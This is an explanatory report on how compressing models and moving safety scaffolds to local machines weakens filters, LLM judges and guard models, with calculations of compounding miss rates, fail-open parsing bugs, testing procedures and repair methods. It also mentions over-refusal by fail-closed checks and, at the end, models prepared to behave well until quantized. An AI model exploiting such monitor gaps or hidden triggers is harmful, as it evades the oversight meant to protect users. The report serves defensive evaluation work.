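- **Misjudged severity.** An agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term in a contract, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon.
- **Rejection of a different but valid reason.** An agent reached the right conclusion about a clause, and the judge failed it because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

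The only remedy for lenient scoring is to cap the score when there is a serious defect. This is a partial fix, and nobody has measured how well it works. It would also depend on something detecting the defect. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors, and praised the error handling as defensive.

Changing the order of the judge's output helped more than rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of stricter wording did not improve the judge's agreement with the reference scores for 54 code collections. Having the judge write its explanation before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a gain of only five collections, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

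All of these tests used one family of hosted models, so they don't show how the arrangement would perform with a small local judge. The mechanical checks had a maintenance problem, much like the outdated list in OpenClaw. The instructions told the model it could make four edits at a time, but the separately written code rejected more than two.

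## What happens when several layers weaken together

A weak judge matters little while the layers before it work, because few harmful replies reach it. But an operator who moves a whole scaffold onto a local machine may weaken every layer that relies on a model. Each weakened layer then misses more harmful replies, and these increases multiply across the layers.

### From 5 in 10,000 to 200

Suppose 10,000 harmful requests reach a scaffold with three layers. The input filter misses 10% of them, the main model complies with 5% of those it receives, and the output judge misses 10% of the harmful replies. Suppose also that the layers fail independently, so a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then 5 harmful replies reach users (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10).

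After the move, the filter misses 20%, the model complies with 20% and the judge misses 50%, so the count rises to 200. The three rates grew twofold, fourfold and fivefold, so their product grew fortyfold. The judge's rate is plausible, since the local judge that Keeman and Keeman trained missed 51% of the failures in its target set. Because the rates multiply, restoring only the judge to its old miss rate would cut the count from 200 to 40.

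In the worst case, every request that gets past the strictest layer also gets past the weaker ones, so they add no protection.

| | Filter misses | Model complies | Judge misses | Harmful replies, independent misses | Harmful replies, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5 | 500 |
| After the move | 20% | 20% | 50% | 200 | 2,000 |

Real scaffolds probably fall somewhere between the last two columns. The exact rate is

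P(filter misses) × P(model complies, given that the filter missed) × P(judge misses, given both)

Testing each layer separately on one general set of requests doesn't give a team the second and third of these numbers. It measures how often the judge misses harmful replies in general, but the team needs to know how often the judge misses harmful replies to requests that have already got past the filter and the model.

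### Requests that fool every layer

Safety engineers often picture layers as slices of Swiss cheese, an image that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies to AI. An accident happens only where the holes in all the slices line up. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of requests that both miss as

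p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. For the weakened filter (20%) and judge (50%), the square root is 0.2. With no correlation both miss 10% of requests, with a correlation of 0.3 they miss 16%, and with 0.5, the highest value these two rates allow, they miss 20%.

Two layers can miss the same requests even if they share no code or training. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are plain and 20% are disguised, and each layer misses 5% of the plain ones and 80% of the disguised ones. Each layer then misses 20% overall. The share that gets past both is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%, rather than the 4% found by multiplying the overall miss rates, because nearly everything that gets through both is disguised.

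*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between layers on 560 proposed agent actions that a safety check should block. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were hosted models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
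| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Any two judges counted as only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers by Yang's stricter measure, while the patterns plus one judge counted as about two. Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra joint misses came from actions that were hard for judges in general, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The cause of the rest is unknown.

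This is a good argument for pairing a model with ordinary code, but the patterns missed 52.9% of the actions in a set involving cloud services and other topics they did not target. An attacker who knew the patterns could also try to evade them, which no one in the experiment did.

Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the scaffold. Extra patterns cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but a stack of those rules and three judges let through exactly the same actions as before, because the judges already caught everything the new patterns caught. Similarly, a layer should be able to get worse without more harm getting out, as long as another layer catches what it now misses. Testing layers one at a time can therefore make compression look safer or more dangerous than it is.

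False alarms add up as well. If three layers each independently block 5% of harmless messages, together they block about 14%. For Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack, an estimate based on separate tests put the false refusal rate at 60%, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%. The separate tests also tended to understate leaks.

### One model in several jobs

Someone whose laptop has room for only one good model may be tempted to use it for everything. Even commercial designs reuse models. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that checks both inputs and outputs with Qwen3-30B-A3B, partly because a single model is simpler to run and maintain.

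The same 4-bit build may filter requests, answer them and judge the answers. If it doesn't recognise a disguised request in Swahili as harmful, it may pass the request, comply with it and then approve its own reply. A bad build also damages all three layers at once, because they use the same rounded weights. The layers won't necessarily all fail on the same request, though, because labelling a request and refusing it are different tasks with different prompts, and the finished reply may make the harm more obvious than the request did.

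The evidence on models judging their own work is mixed. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), some open models classed nearly all of their own family's replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that an outside judge did not count as refusals. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Qwen3-8B chose between two versions of its own work on tasks unrelated to safety and was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Qwen may simply be the weaker judge.

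*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) separates these two explanations better because three models judged the same answers. Judges caught errors in their own model's answers only 0.5 points less often than the other judges did, with an interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. The errors were planted in answers based on documents, so the result may not apply to harmful replies. No one has measured the overlap between filtering, refusing and judging when one small quantized model does all three.

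### Verdicts the software can't read

About 16% of the verdicts from the 4-bit build of Keeman and Keeman's judge were unreadable. When a verdict is unreadable, a check that "fails open" lets the reply through, and one that "fails closed" blocks it.

Suppose a judge gives unreadable verdicts on 16% of both harmful and harmless replies. When its verdicts are readable, it misses 50% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

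| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.50 = 58% | 0.84 × 0.02 = 1.7% |
| Block | 0.84 × 0.50 = 42% | 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.02 = 17.7% |

If the layers' misses are independent, the weakened scaffold from the first example would let through 232 harmful replies per 10,000 requests under the first policy and 168 under the second.

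When the system blocks every reply whose verdict is unreadable, more than one in six harmless replies disappears, and users complain on the first day. If the operator chooses to approve those replies instead, the false-alarm rate improves slightly, from 2% to 1.7%, and the operator would have to count parse failures separately to notice the fault. The true miss rate could also be higher than 58%, because a judge that finds many faults may write a longer verdict that is more likely to fail to parse.

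*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model, and found code that fails open in 30 of the systems. For example, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional check in which a model decides whether an action complies with a security policy. The code allows the action if the model's answer is empty or can't be parsed, or if the call fails. Two later guards would block the action if they received an error, but the check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval.

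The research tool STORM prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to answer exactly "Yes." or "No." Its code rejects the topic only if the answer starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or "I can't help with that" counts as approval. With a small model that follows the format less reliably, STORM would approve more topics even if the model's judgement were the same.

Most of these gaps don't let an attacker in by themselves. Of the 146 that Weng and colleagues found, only one involved a missing check that would have hindered an attack they considered feasible. But a model that breaks the format in 16% of its verdicts would reach these parts of the code far more often than a model that almost never breaks it.

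*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki et al., 2026) measures the downside of failing closed. Its system checks a mental-health chatbot's replies against four rules set by clinicians. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B answers questions about each conversation, such as whether the user is in acute distress, and code applies the rules to the answers. If the model leaves an answer undetermined, the code defaults to the more dangerous possibility.

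After the team reworded the questions, the system blocked 16.0% of replies to 500 borderline prompts, up from 6.0%. In 56 cases, the model strayed from the required format and left the question about acute distress undetermined, and the code blocked all 56 replies. It blocked only 5.4% of the other 444. The prompts came from a test of over-refusal, so the system might block a smaller share of replies in ordinary conversations. The clinicians saw these drawbacks and kept the cautious setting.

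Sending unclear cases to a person is a third option, but only if someone is there to review them. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. The judge misses 1.4% of the 560 if a reviewer stops those 47 actions, and 9.8% if nobody does.

Some format errors produce a readable but wrong verdict. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a guard that writes two line breaks before its label, so code that compared the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the first position measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The fix was to check that the two labels together hold nearly all the probability at that position, and to treat anything else as a format failure.

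### A strong gate in front of a weak model

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026) tested several layers together. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, apparently the base version without chat training, which would explain why it refused so little. Of the 720 harmful prompts, 520 were mostly blunt ones from AdvBench and 200 were harder ones from XSTest. Another 250 XSTest prompts were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

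The input gate blocked prompts that Jev scored at 0.50 or higher. The tiered gate used thresholds of 0.30 and 0.90, and Jev checked the replies to prompts that scored between them.

| Configuration | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Input gate | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiered gate | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

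"Answered" means a keyword counter found no refusal. One of the researchers read 40 of the unprotected model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 34 were harmful.

The input gate let through 22 harmful prompts, and the model answered 17 of them. If the gate and the model failed independently, the model would have answered about 16. This is weak evidence of independence, because the model could have answered at most 22 even if it had failed on every prompt the gate missed. With a model that refuses so little, nearly all the protection comes from the gate. If the gate's miss rate rose from 3% to 20%, the system would answer about 15% of harmful prompts.

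The tiered gate's output check blocked 7 of 36 replies to harmful prompts and 6 of 43 replies to harmless ones, so it added little protection. One possible reason is that the check used Jev again on the same requests it had been unable to classify confidently. But Jev was also given each reply without the prompt, and some of the 36 replies may have been harmless.

Adjusting the single gate's threshold reduced answers to harmful prompts more than adding the second check did. With the single gate set at 0.765, the system answered 4.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.6% for the tiered gate, and both setups refused 4.0% of harmless prompts. Retuning the tiered gate lowered its rate of harmful prompts answered to 3.9%, but the researchers chose these thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the best tiered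 policy used no output check.

### Poland's layered safeguard

Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe a fuller scaffold, built for a family of open Polish models with 8 to 70 billion weights. A consortium of six Polish institutions developed the models with government funding. Their safeguard, called Guard, is a separate server that sits between the user and the model. A message passes through it as follows:

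1. A privacy detector replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders, in both requests and replies.
2. Three small classifiers look for harmful, erotic and aggressive content, and keyword rules look for slurs and known jailbreak phrases. Guard can apply different filters to requests and replies.
3. If a reply fails a check, Guard can ask the main model to revise it, then check the new version before sending it.

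The last step works only when Guard holds back the whole reply. If the reply appears as the model writes it, Guard checks each sentence and stops at the first violation, but the user may already have read the sentences before it.

The classifiers are versions of HerBERT, a Polish encoder, so compressing the chat model wouldn't change how they classify text, but it could change how often the model refuses and how well it revises a rejected reply. The harmful-content classifier caught 93.6% of the examples in its test set, while the aggression classifier caught 68%, with a precision of 64%. The paper reports an F1 of 0.760 for the aggression classifier, which must be an error because F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall.

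An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 items to test the whole stack, including 1,000 that the stack should reject. The published scores are consistent with Guard stopping about 920 of those and wrongly blocking about 30 of the 600 acceptable items. Because the layers were tested together, the results reflect any overlap between them, which separate tests of the classifiers would miss.

Kocoń and colleagues say that Guard reduces unsafe replies by an order of magnitude. If about 8% of the forbidden items still got through with Guard, the unprotected model would have had to fail on roughly 80%, but the published results for Guard include no run without it. The results also don't compare the main model at different precisions.

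### Hosted and local versions of a whole system

No published experiment appears to have tested the same complete safety scaffold on both large hosted models and small quantized ones. Researchers have only tested the layers separately. The fortyfold rise in the first example is therefore a calculated estimate, and the real figure for any particular scaffold could be much smaller or larger.

The closest comparisons measure whether a system does its job. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) tested three versions of a home-automation agent on 20 tasks. The version with only hosted models completed 15, the version with both hosted and local models also completed 15, and the version with only local models completed 12. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In one case, the fully hosted version was less careful than the others. Asked to turn on the lights when the living-room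 door opened, it switched on every light in the house, while the versions with local models replied that there was no door sensor.

*From Cloud to Edge* (2026) compared cloud and fully local versions of a system that warns drivers about potholes. A judge model from the same family as the cloud system's text generator rated the warnings without being told which version wrote them. It rated the local version less safe than the cloud version, the reverse of what human raters found, so a team relying on it would have abandoned the local version as unsafe. A similar comparison of two safety scaffolds would therefore need people to label at least some of the replies.

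## Testing and repairing the version that is deployed

An operator can run a smaller comparison before relying on a local build, by testing it against the model it came from. The audits' methods, and some of their mistakes, suggest this procedure:

1. Write down exactly what will run: the model file and its maker, the program, the chat template, the system prompt and the sampling settings.
2. Run the 16-bit original, an 8-bit build and the build intended for use, all in the same program, with the same prompts in the same order.
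3. Send about 500 harmful requests, some plain and some written as jailbreaks, and a few hundred harmless ones, including some that sound dangerous.
4. Add open-ended tasks like the ones the assistant will really do, and grade the whole answer.
5. Repeat the test in every language that users write in.
6. Sort the replies into refusals, harmful help, harmless help and nonsense.
7. Give the guard model and the judge some replies with known labels. Count the failures each one misses, the harmless replies it flags and the verdicts that the software can't read.
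8. Have people label a share of the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
9. Send the harmful requests through the assembled scaffold and count how many harmful replies reach the user.

If the original model is too large for the local machine, the operator can rent a server to run it or use the 8-bit build as the baseline. With an 8-bit baseline, the test can't detect damage that both builds share. A team with many candidate builds could use Kadadekar's refusal-wording screen to decide which to test first.

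The 8-bit build shows how many answers change when the weights have barely changed, but some 8-bit formats add noise. With LLM.int8(), a model's answers vary with how the prompts are grouped. Abbas and colleagues tested six models and found that, in each one, rearranging the prompts changed 57% to 119% as many multiple-choice answers as moving from 16 to 8 bits did. The effect disappeared when the activations stayed at 16 bits, so an 8-bit format that rounds only the weights makes a better comparison.

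Testing only in English can miss safety losses in other languages. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, a 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies to 87.0% of harmful English prompts, compared with 87.1% for the original model. In Korean the rate fell from 81.3% to 74.5%, and in Arabic from 81.4% to 72.3%.

The same paper's SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B shows why nonsense needs to be counted separately. Almost all of its output was invalid. It gave no unsafe answers to the English prompts, but it had an attack success rate of 100% on two other safety tests, whose automatic graders had no category for nonsense. The failure was easy to detect with an ordinary usefulness test, where the build's win rate against an older model's answers fell from 60% to 0.2%.

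The choice of automatic labeller can also determine the result. On a sample of human-labelled replies to harmful requests, Abbas and colleagues' original keyword counter found only 33% of the refusals. The sample deliberately included replies that the counter was known to miss, but even with those excluded, it found only 60% of the refusals. A corrected counter found 80%, and WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion weights, found 95%.

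### Counting the changes in each direction

Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama-3.2-3B shows how to analyse the results. It used 400 prompts, and the overall rates imply these counts:

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

Only the 67 changed answers help show whether the rate shifted. If quantization had no overall effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The expected count in each direction would be 33.5, with a standard deviation of √67 ÷ 2 = 4.1. The observed 54 is five standard deviations above that, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in two million tries.

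The size of the shift is (13 − 54) ÷ 400, or −10.25 percentage points. With b and c as the numbers of changes in each direction and n as the number of prompts, its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(67 − 4.2) ÷ 400 = 2.0 percentage points

The true drop in compliance is therefore probably between 6 and 14 points, well beyond the 8-bit build's change of 1.3.

A smaller test can easily miss a smaller change. Suppose that quantization turns 10% of a model's replies from harmless to harmful and 5% from harmful to harmless, a net rise of 5 percentage points in harmful replies. On 500 prompts, the operator would expect about 50 replies to become harmful and 25 to become harmless, which is strong evidence that quantization increased harmful replies. On 50 prompts, a typical result would be 5 and 2. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least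 that uneven would still occur 45% of the time.

With 50 prompts, the test would find a statistically significant change about 7% of the time, and in 23% of tests the build would appear at least as safe as the original. Detecting the change four times out of five would take about 470 prompts, or more for models whose answers flip more often.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports tests of tool use in Polish on 67 tasks. The 8-bit build of a 7-billion-weight model solved 4 tasks that the 4-bit build failed, and the 4-bit build solved 8 that the 8-bit build failed. The 4-bit build therefore scored 6 points higher, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance 39% of the time if the two builds were equally good. The same tasks were enough to show the collapse at 2 bits, where the 8-bit build solved 21 tasks that the 2-bit build failed and failed only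 1 that the 2-bit build solved. A short test is therefore useful for finding a broken build, but not for approving one that seems to work.

A result that isn't significant doesn't count as a pass either. Kaya used a stricter rule, calling two versions equivalent only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the shift lay within 5 percentage points of zero. With 50 prompts and 15% of answers changing, that interval would extend about 9 points in each direction, so even a build with exactly the same rate as its original would fail, and the operator would have to collect more data.

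### Using human labels where they help most

An operator can follow Kaya in labelling by hand every pair of replies on which the judge's verdicts differ and only a sample of the rest. Compared with Kaya's, the sample should include more pairs in which the judge rated both replies harmless, because those pairs are likely to contain most of the harm it missed.

It also helps to decide in advance when to stop trusting the judge. Kaya had set a minimum kappa of 0.60 between the judge and the human labels. Agreement was below that for two of the three models, so Kaya gave priority to the human labels in the main stress test.

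Operators can also test a judge by editing a reply so that the correct verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven judges this way on scientific claims. The judges kept their verdicts about 94% of the time when an edit left the correct verdict unchanged, but changed them only 32% of the time when a small edit changed the correct verdict. A clinic could take a good reply to a user in crisis, delete the advice to call for help, and check whether the judge lowers its score. If the score stays the same, the judge is unsuitable for that task, even if its verdicts are consistent.

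### Replacing a build that fails

The simplest repair is to use a different build, since one 4-bit file may shift where another, such as Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Qwen2.5-3B, does not. This requires downloading another file and testing again. Moving up to 8 bits takes about twice the memory of 4 bits but requires no training.

Researchers have also proposed repairs that change how a model is quantized or trained. Most of these repairs need the original weights and a data-centre processor, so a developer or a publisher of builds is more likely to use them than someone with a laptop.

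### Q-resafe: training a build on its original's replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, patch the weights after quantization. Their method has four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the original and to the quantized build. Treat the original's reply as the better one and the build's as the worse one.
2. Score each weight's importance to safety by multiplying it by the loss gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Select the top 60%.
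3. Train only those weights to prefer the original's replies, using DPO, and repeat the selection at intervals.
4. Round the changes to the same low-bit format as the rest of the build.

For each pair of replies, the training minimises

L = −log σ(β · [ln(p_w ÷ p_w⁰) − ln(p_l ÷ p_l⁰)])

Here p_w is the probability that the patched build assigns to the better reply, and p_l is the probability it assigns to the worse one. The superscript 0 marks the same probabilities before patching. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. If training doubles p_w and halves p_l, the bracket becomes ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39 and the loss falls.

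The table shows the percentage of harmful instructions to which each 4-bit version gave a harmful answer. All the quantization methods in the table involved some training, which for these results used harmless conversations.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 25.3 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 39.4 |
| Q-resafe | 1.8 | 10.1 |

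The patch nearly restored both models, and the Llama build scored slightly higher than the original on a conversation test. Training took 1.2 processor-hours on data-centre hardware. The patched Llama file was 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 2.8 for the QLoRA version.

Updating only selected weights mainly saved time. Ordinary DPO brought the rates for the QLoRA and LLM-QAT builds down to 2.4% and 1.5%, practically the same as Q-resafe, but took 3.8 and 9.6 hours. Selecting too few weights removed much of the benefit. When Chen and colleagues updated only the top 20%, the Llama build still answered 13.9% of the harmful instructions.

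Some of the damage that Q-resafe repaired may have come from training rather than rounding, since training on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. The damage is also unusually large. Chen and colleagues report a 19.2% attack success rate under LLM.int8(), an 8-bit format that barely changed the harmful-answer rate of Llama-3.1-8B in the study of critical weight protection. Their safety test included the instruction to "always execute users' instructions" in the system prompt, which may have made weakened refusals easier to expose.

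The researchers didn't report how often the patched builds refused harmless requests. Both models were already old in 2025, and no independent group appears to have tested the full method on newer ones.

### Keeping safety-related weights at 16 bits

Critical weight protection avoids retraining. It calculates how sensitive the loss on safety examples is to each weight, and subtracts the weight's sensitivity on general text:

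safety score = I_safe − β · I_general

Each I is the average squared gradient over 128 examples. A weight scores high if it matters more for safety than for general ability. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to harmful prompts.

| Model and language | 16-bit original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
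|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |

Llama's gain in Korean is too large to come only from preserving existing safety. Keeping more of the original weights should bring a build closer to the original model, but this one was 51 points safer than that model. Only 26% of the original's Korean replies were unsafe, while 58% were invalid (nonsense). Making every unsafe reply safe would explain only about half of the gain, and much of the rest must come from the invalid replies. The paper doesn't explain why partial quantization would make a model more coherent in Korean.

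The memory cost is a larger problem for local use. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 gives an average of

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

An 8-billion-weight model would need about 11 gigabytes, compared with 8 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits. Except for the broken Gemma build, the paper's own 8-bit builds mostly stayed close to their originals, so an ordinary 8-bit build would usually be a smaller and simpler choice. Protecting only 20% of the weights is more practical, at an average of 6.4 bits per weight. That version of Llama gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time on one English test, compared with 6.1% for the original, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

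The paper also partly tests Q-resafe independently, by using Q-resafe's importance score to choose which weights to keep at 16 bits. This tests how Q-resafe selects weights, but not the training that follows. The paper concludes that its own score works better, but using Q-resafe's score led to fewer harmful answers on one of the two safety tests, at all three levels of protection, and more on the other. No independent test of critical weight protection has come to light.

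### Training a model to withstand small changes

A developer could instead prepare the model before anyone quantizes it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, begin with 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then add a short stage that measures the safety loss after small random changes to the weights. For weights θ, a random direction v and a small step β, the update uses

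g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] ÷ (2β) · v

where f is the loss on safety examples. If moving along v raises the loss and moving the opposite way lowers it, training shifts the weights the opposite way. Because the method always measures the loss at slightly altered weights, it favours settings where safety survives small errors, including rounding errors. It applies these updates to the layers whose disturbance weakens safety most.

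The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully, according to three automatic measures. The last measure only checks whether the reply opens with a typical refusal.

| Version | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Original, 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| After ordinary safety training, 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
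| After the extra stage, 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The extra stage made no difference on the first measure and a small difference on the second. Its largest gain was on the refusal phrases, the measure most easily affected by a change in wording. It helped somewhat more when Liu and colleagues also rounded the activations to 4 bits, lowering the first measure from 14.7% to 12.3%.

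Updating only the most sensitive layers did not always help either. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, updating all the layers did better on all three measures, at 6.7%, 5.7% and 8.3%.

The extra stage adds only about 13% to the training time and uses a third of the first stage's memory, but the first stage needs about 80 gigabytes of processor memory. Safety training also lowered the 4-bit model's average score on general tasks by 2.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen2-7B. The main results don't include how often the model refuses harmless requests, so some of the apparent safety could be excessive caution. No independent replication appears to exist.

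Other methods address safety during rounding. *Q-realign* (2026) tries to preserve the model's activations on harmless prompts while pushing its activations on harmful prompts further away from them. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this approach is better than patching the model afterward, because patching needs extra curated data and loses some of the efficiency that makes post-training quantization attractive.

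Any of these repairs produces a new build, so the operator should repeat the whole test. In the 4-bit medical models, two attempts to recover lost accuracy raised one exam score and lowered another, so repeating only the test that prompted the repair could miss new harm.

### Naming the version that was tested

A safety report is less useful if readers can't tell which version it describes. In August 2026, Ferrara argued that an evaluation is valid only for the version the evaluator ran, so developers and auditors should state its precision and configuration. Ferrara also wants official evaluations to include long open-ended answers in several languages, because refusal and multiple-choice tests can miss changes caused by compression. Naming the version would take almost no work. The wider testing would take more, but it would help find changes that a precision label can't reveal.

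Ferrara adds that precision labels understate a build's compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but that range may instead describe how much smaller the builds were than their originals. The builds in Ferrara's July study ranged from about 5 bits per weight to about 1.1, and dividing 16 by those numbers gives 3.2 and 14.5. The labels are still too vague for a safety report, since two "4-bit" builds can behave differently. A report should give the method, the settings, the actual bits per weight and a digital fingerprint of the file.

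Ferrara names the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that rely increasingly on evaluations. Neither has a specific rule for quantized copies. Under the EU act's recitals, someone who modifies a general-purpose model should have duties only for the modification. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat that person as the provider of a new model only if the change used more than a third of the original's training computation, and ordinary quantization uses a tiny fraction of that.

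SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, but doesn't specify whether quantization counts as a substantial modification. It also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than it takes to train a typical laptop model. Someone who publishes a 4-bit copy of a small open model is therefore unlikely to have to retest it under either law.

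Operators need to know who made a build and who published the original weights, as well as the build's precision, because someone can prepare a model to behave well until it is quantized. Hosted services should disclose the same information, because they too may serve a model at different precisions under one name.
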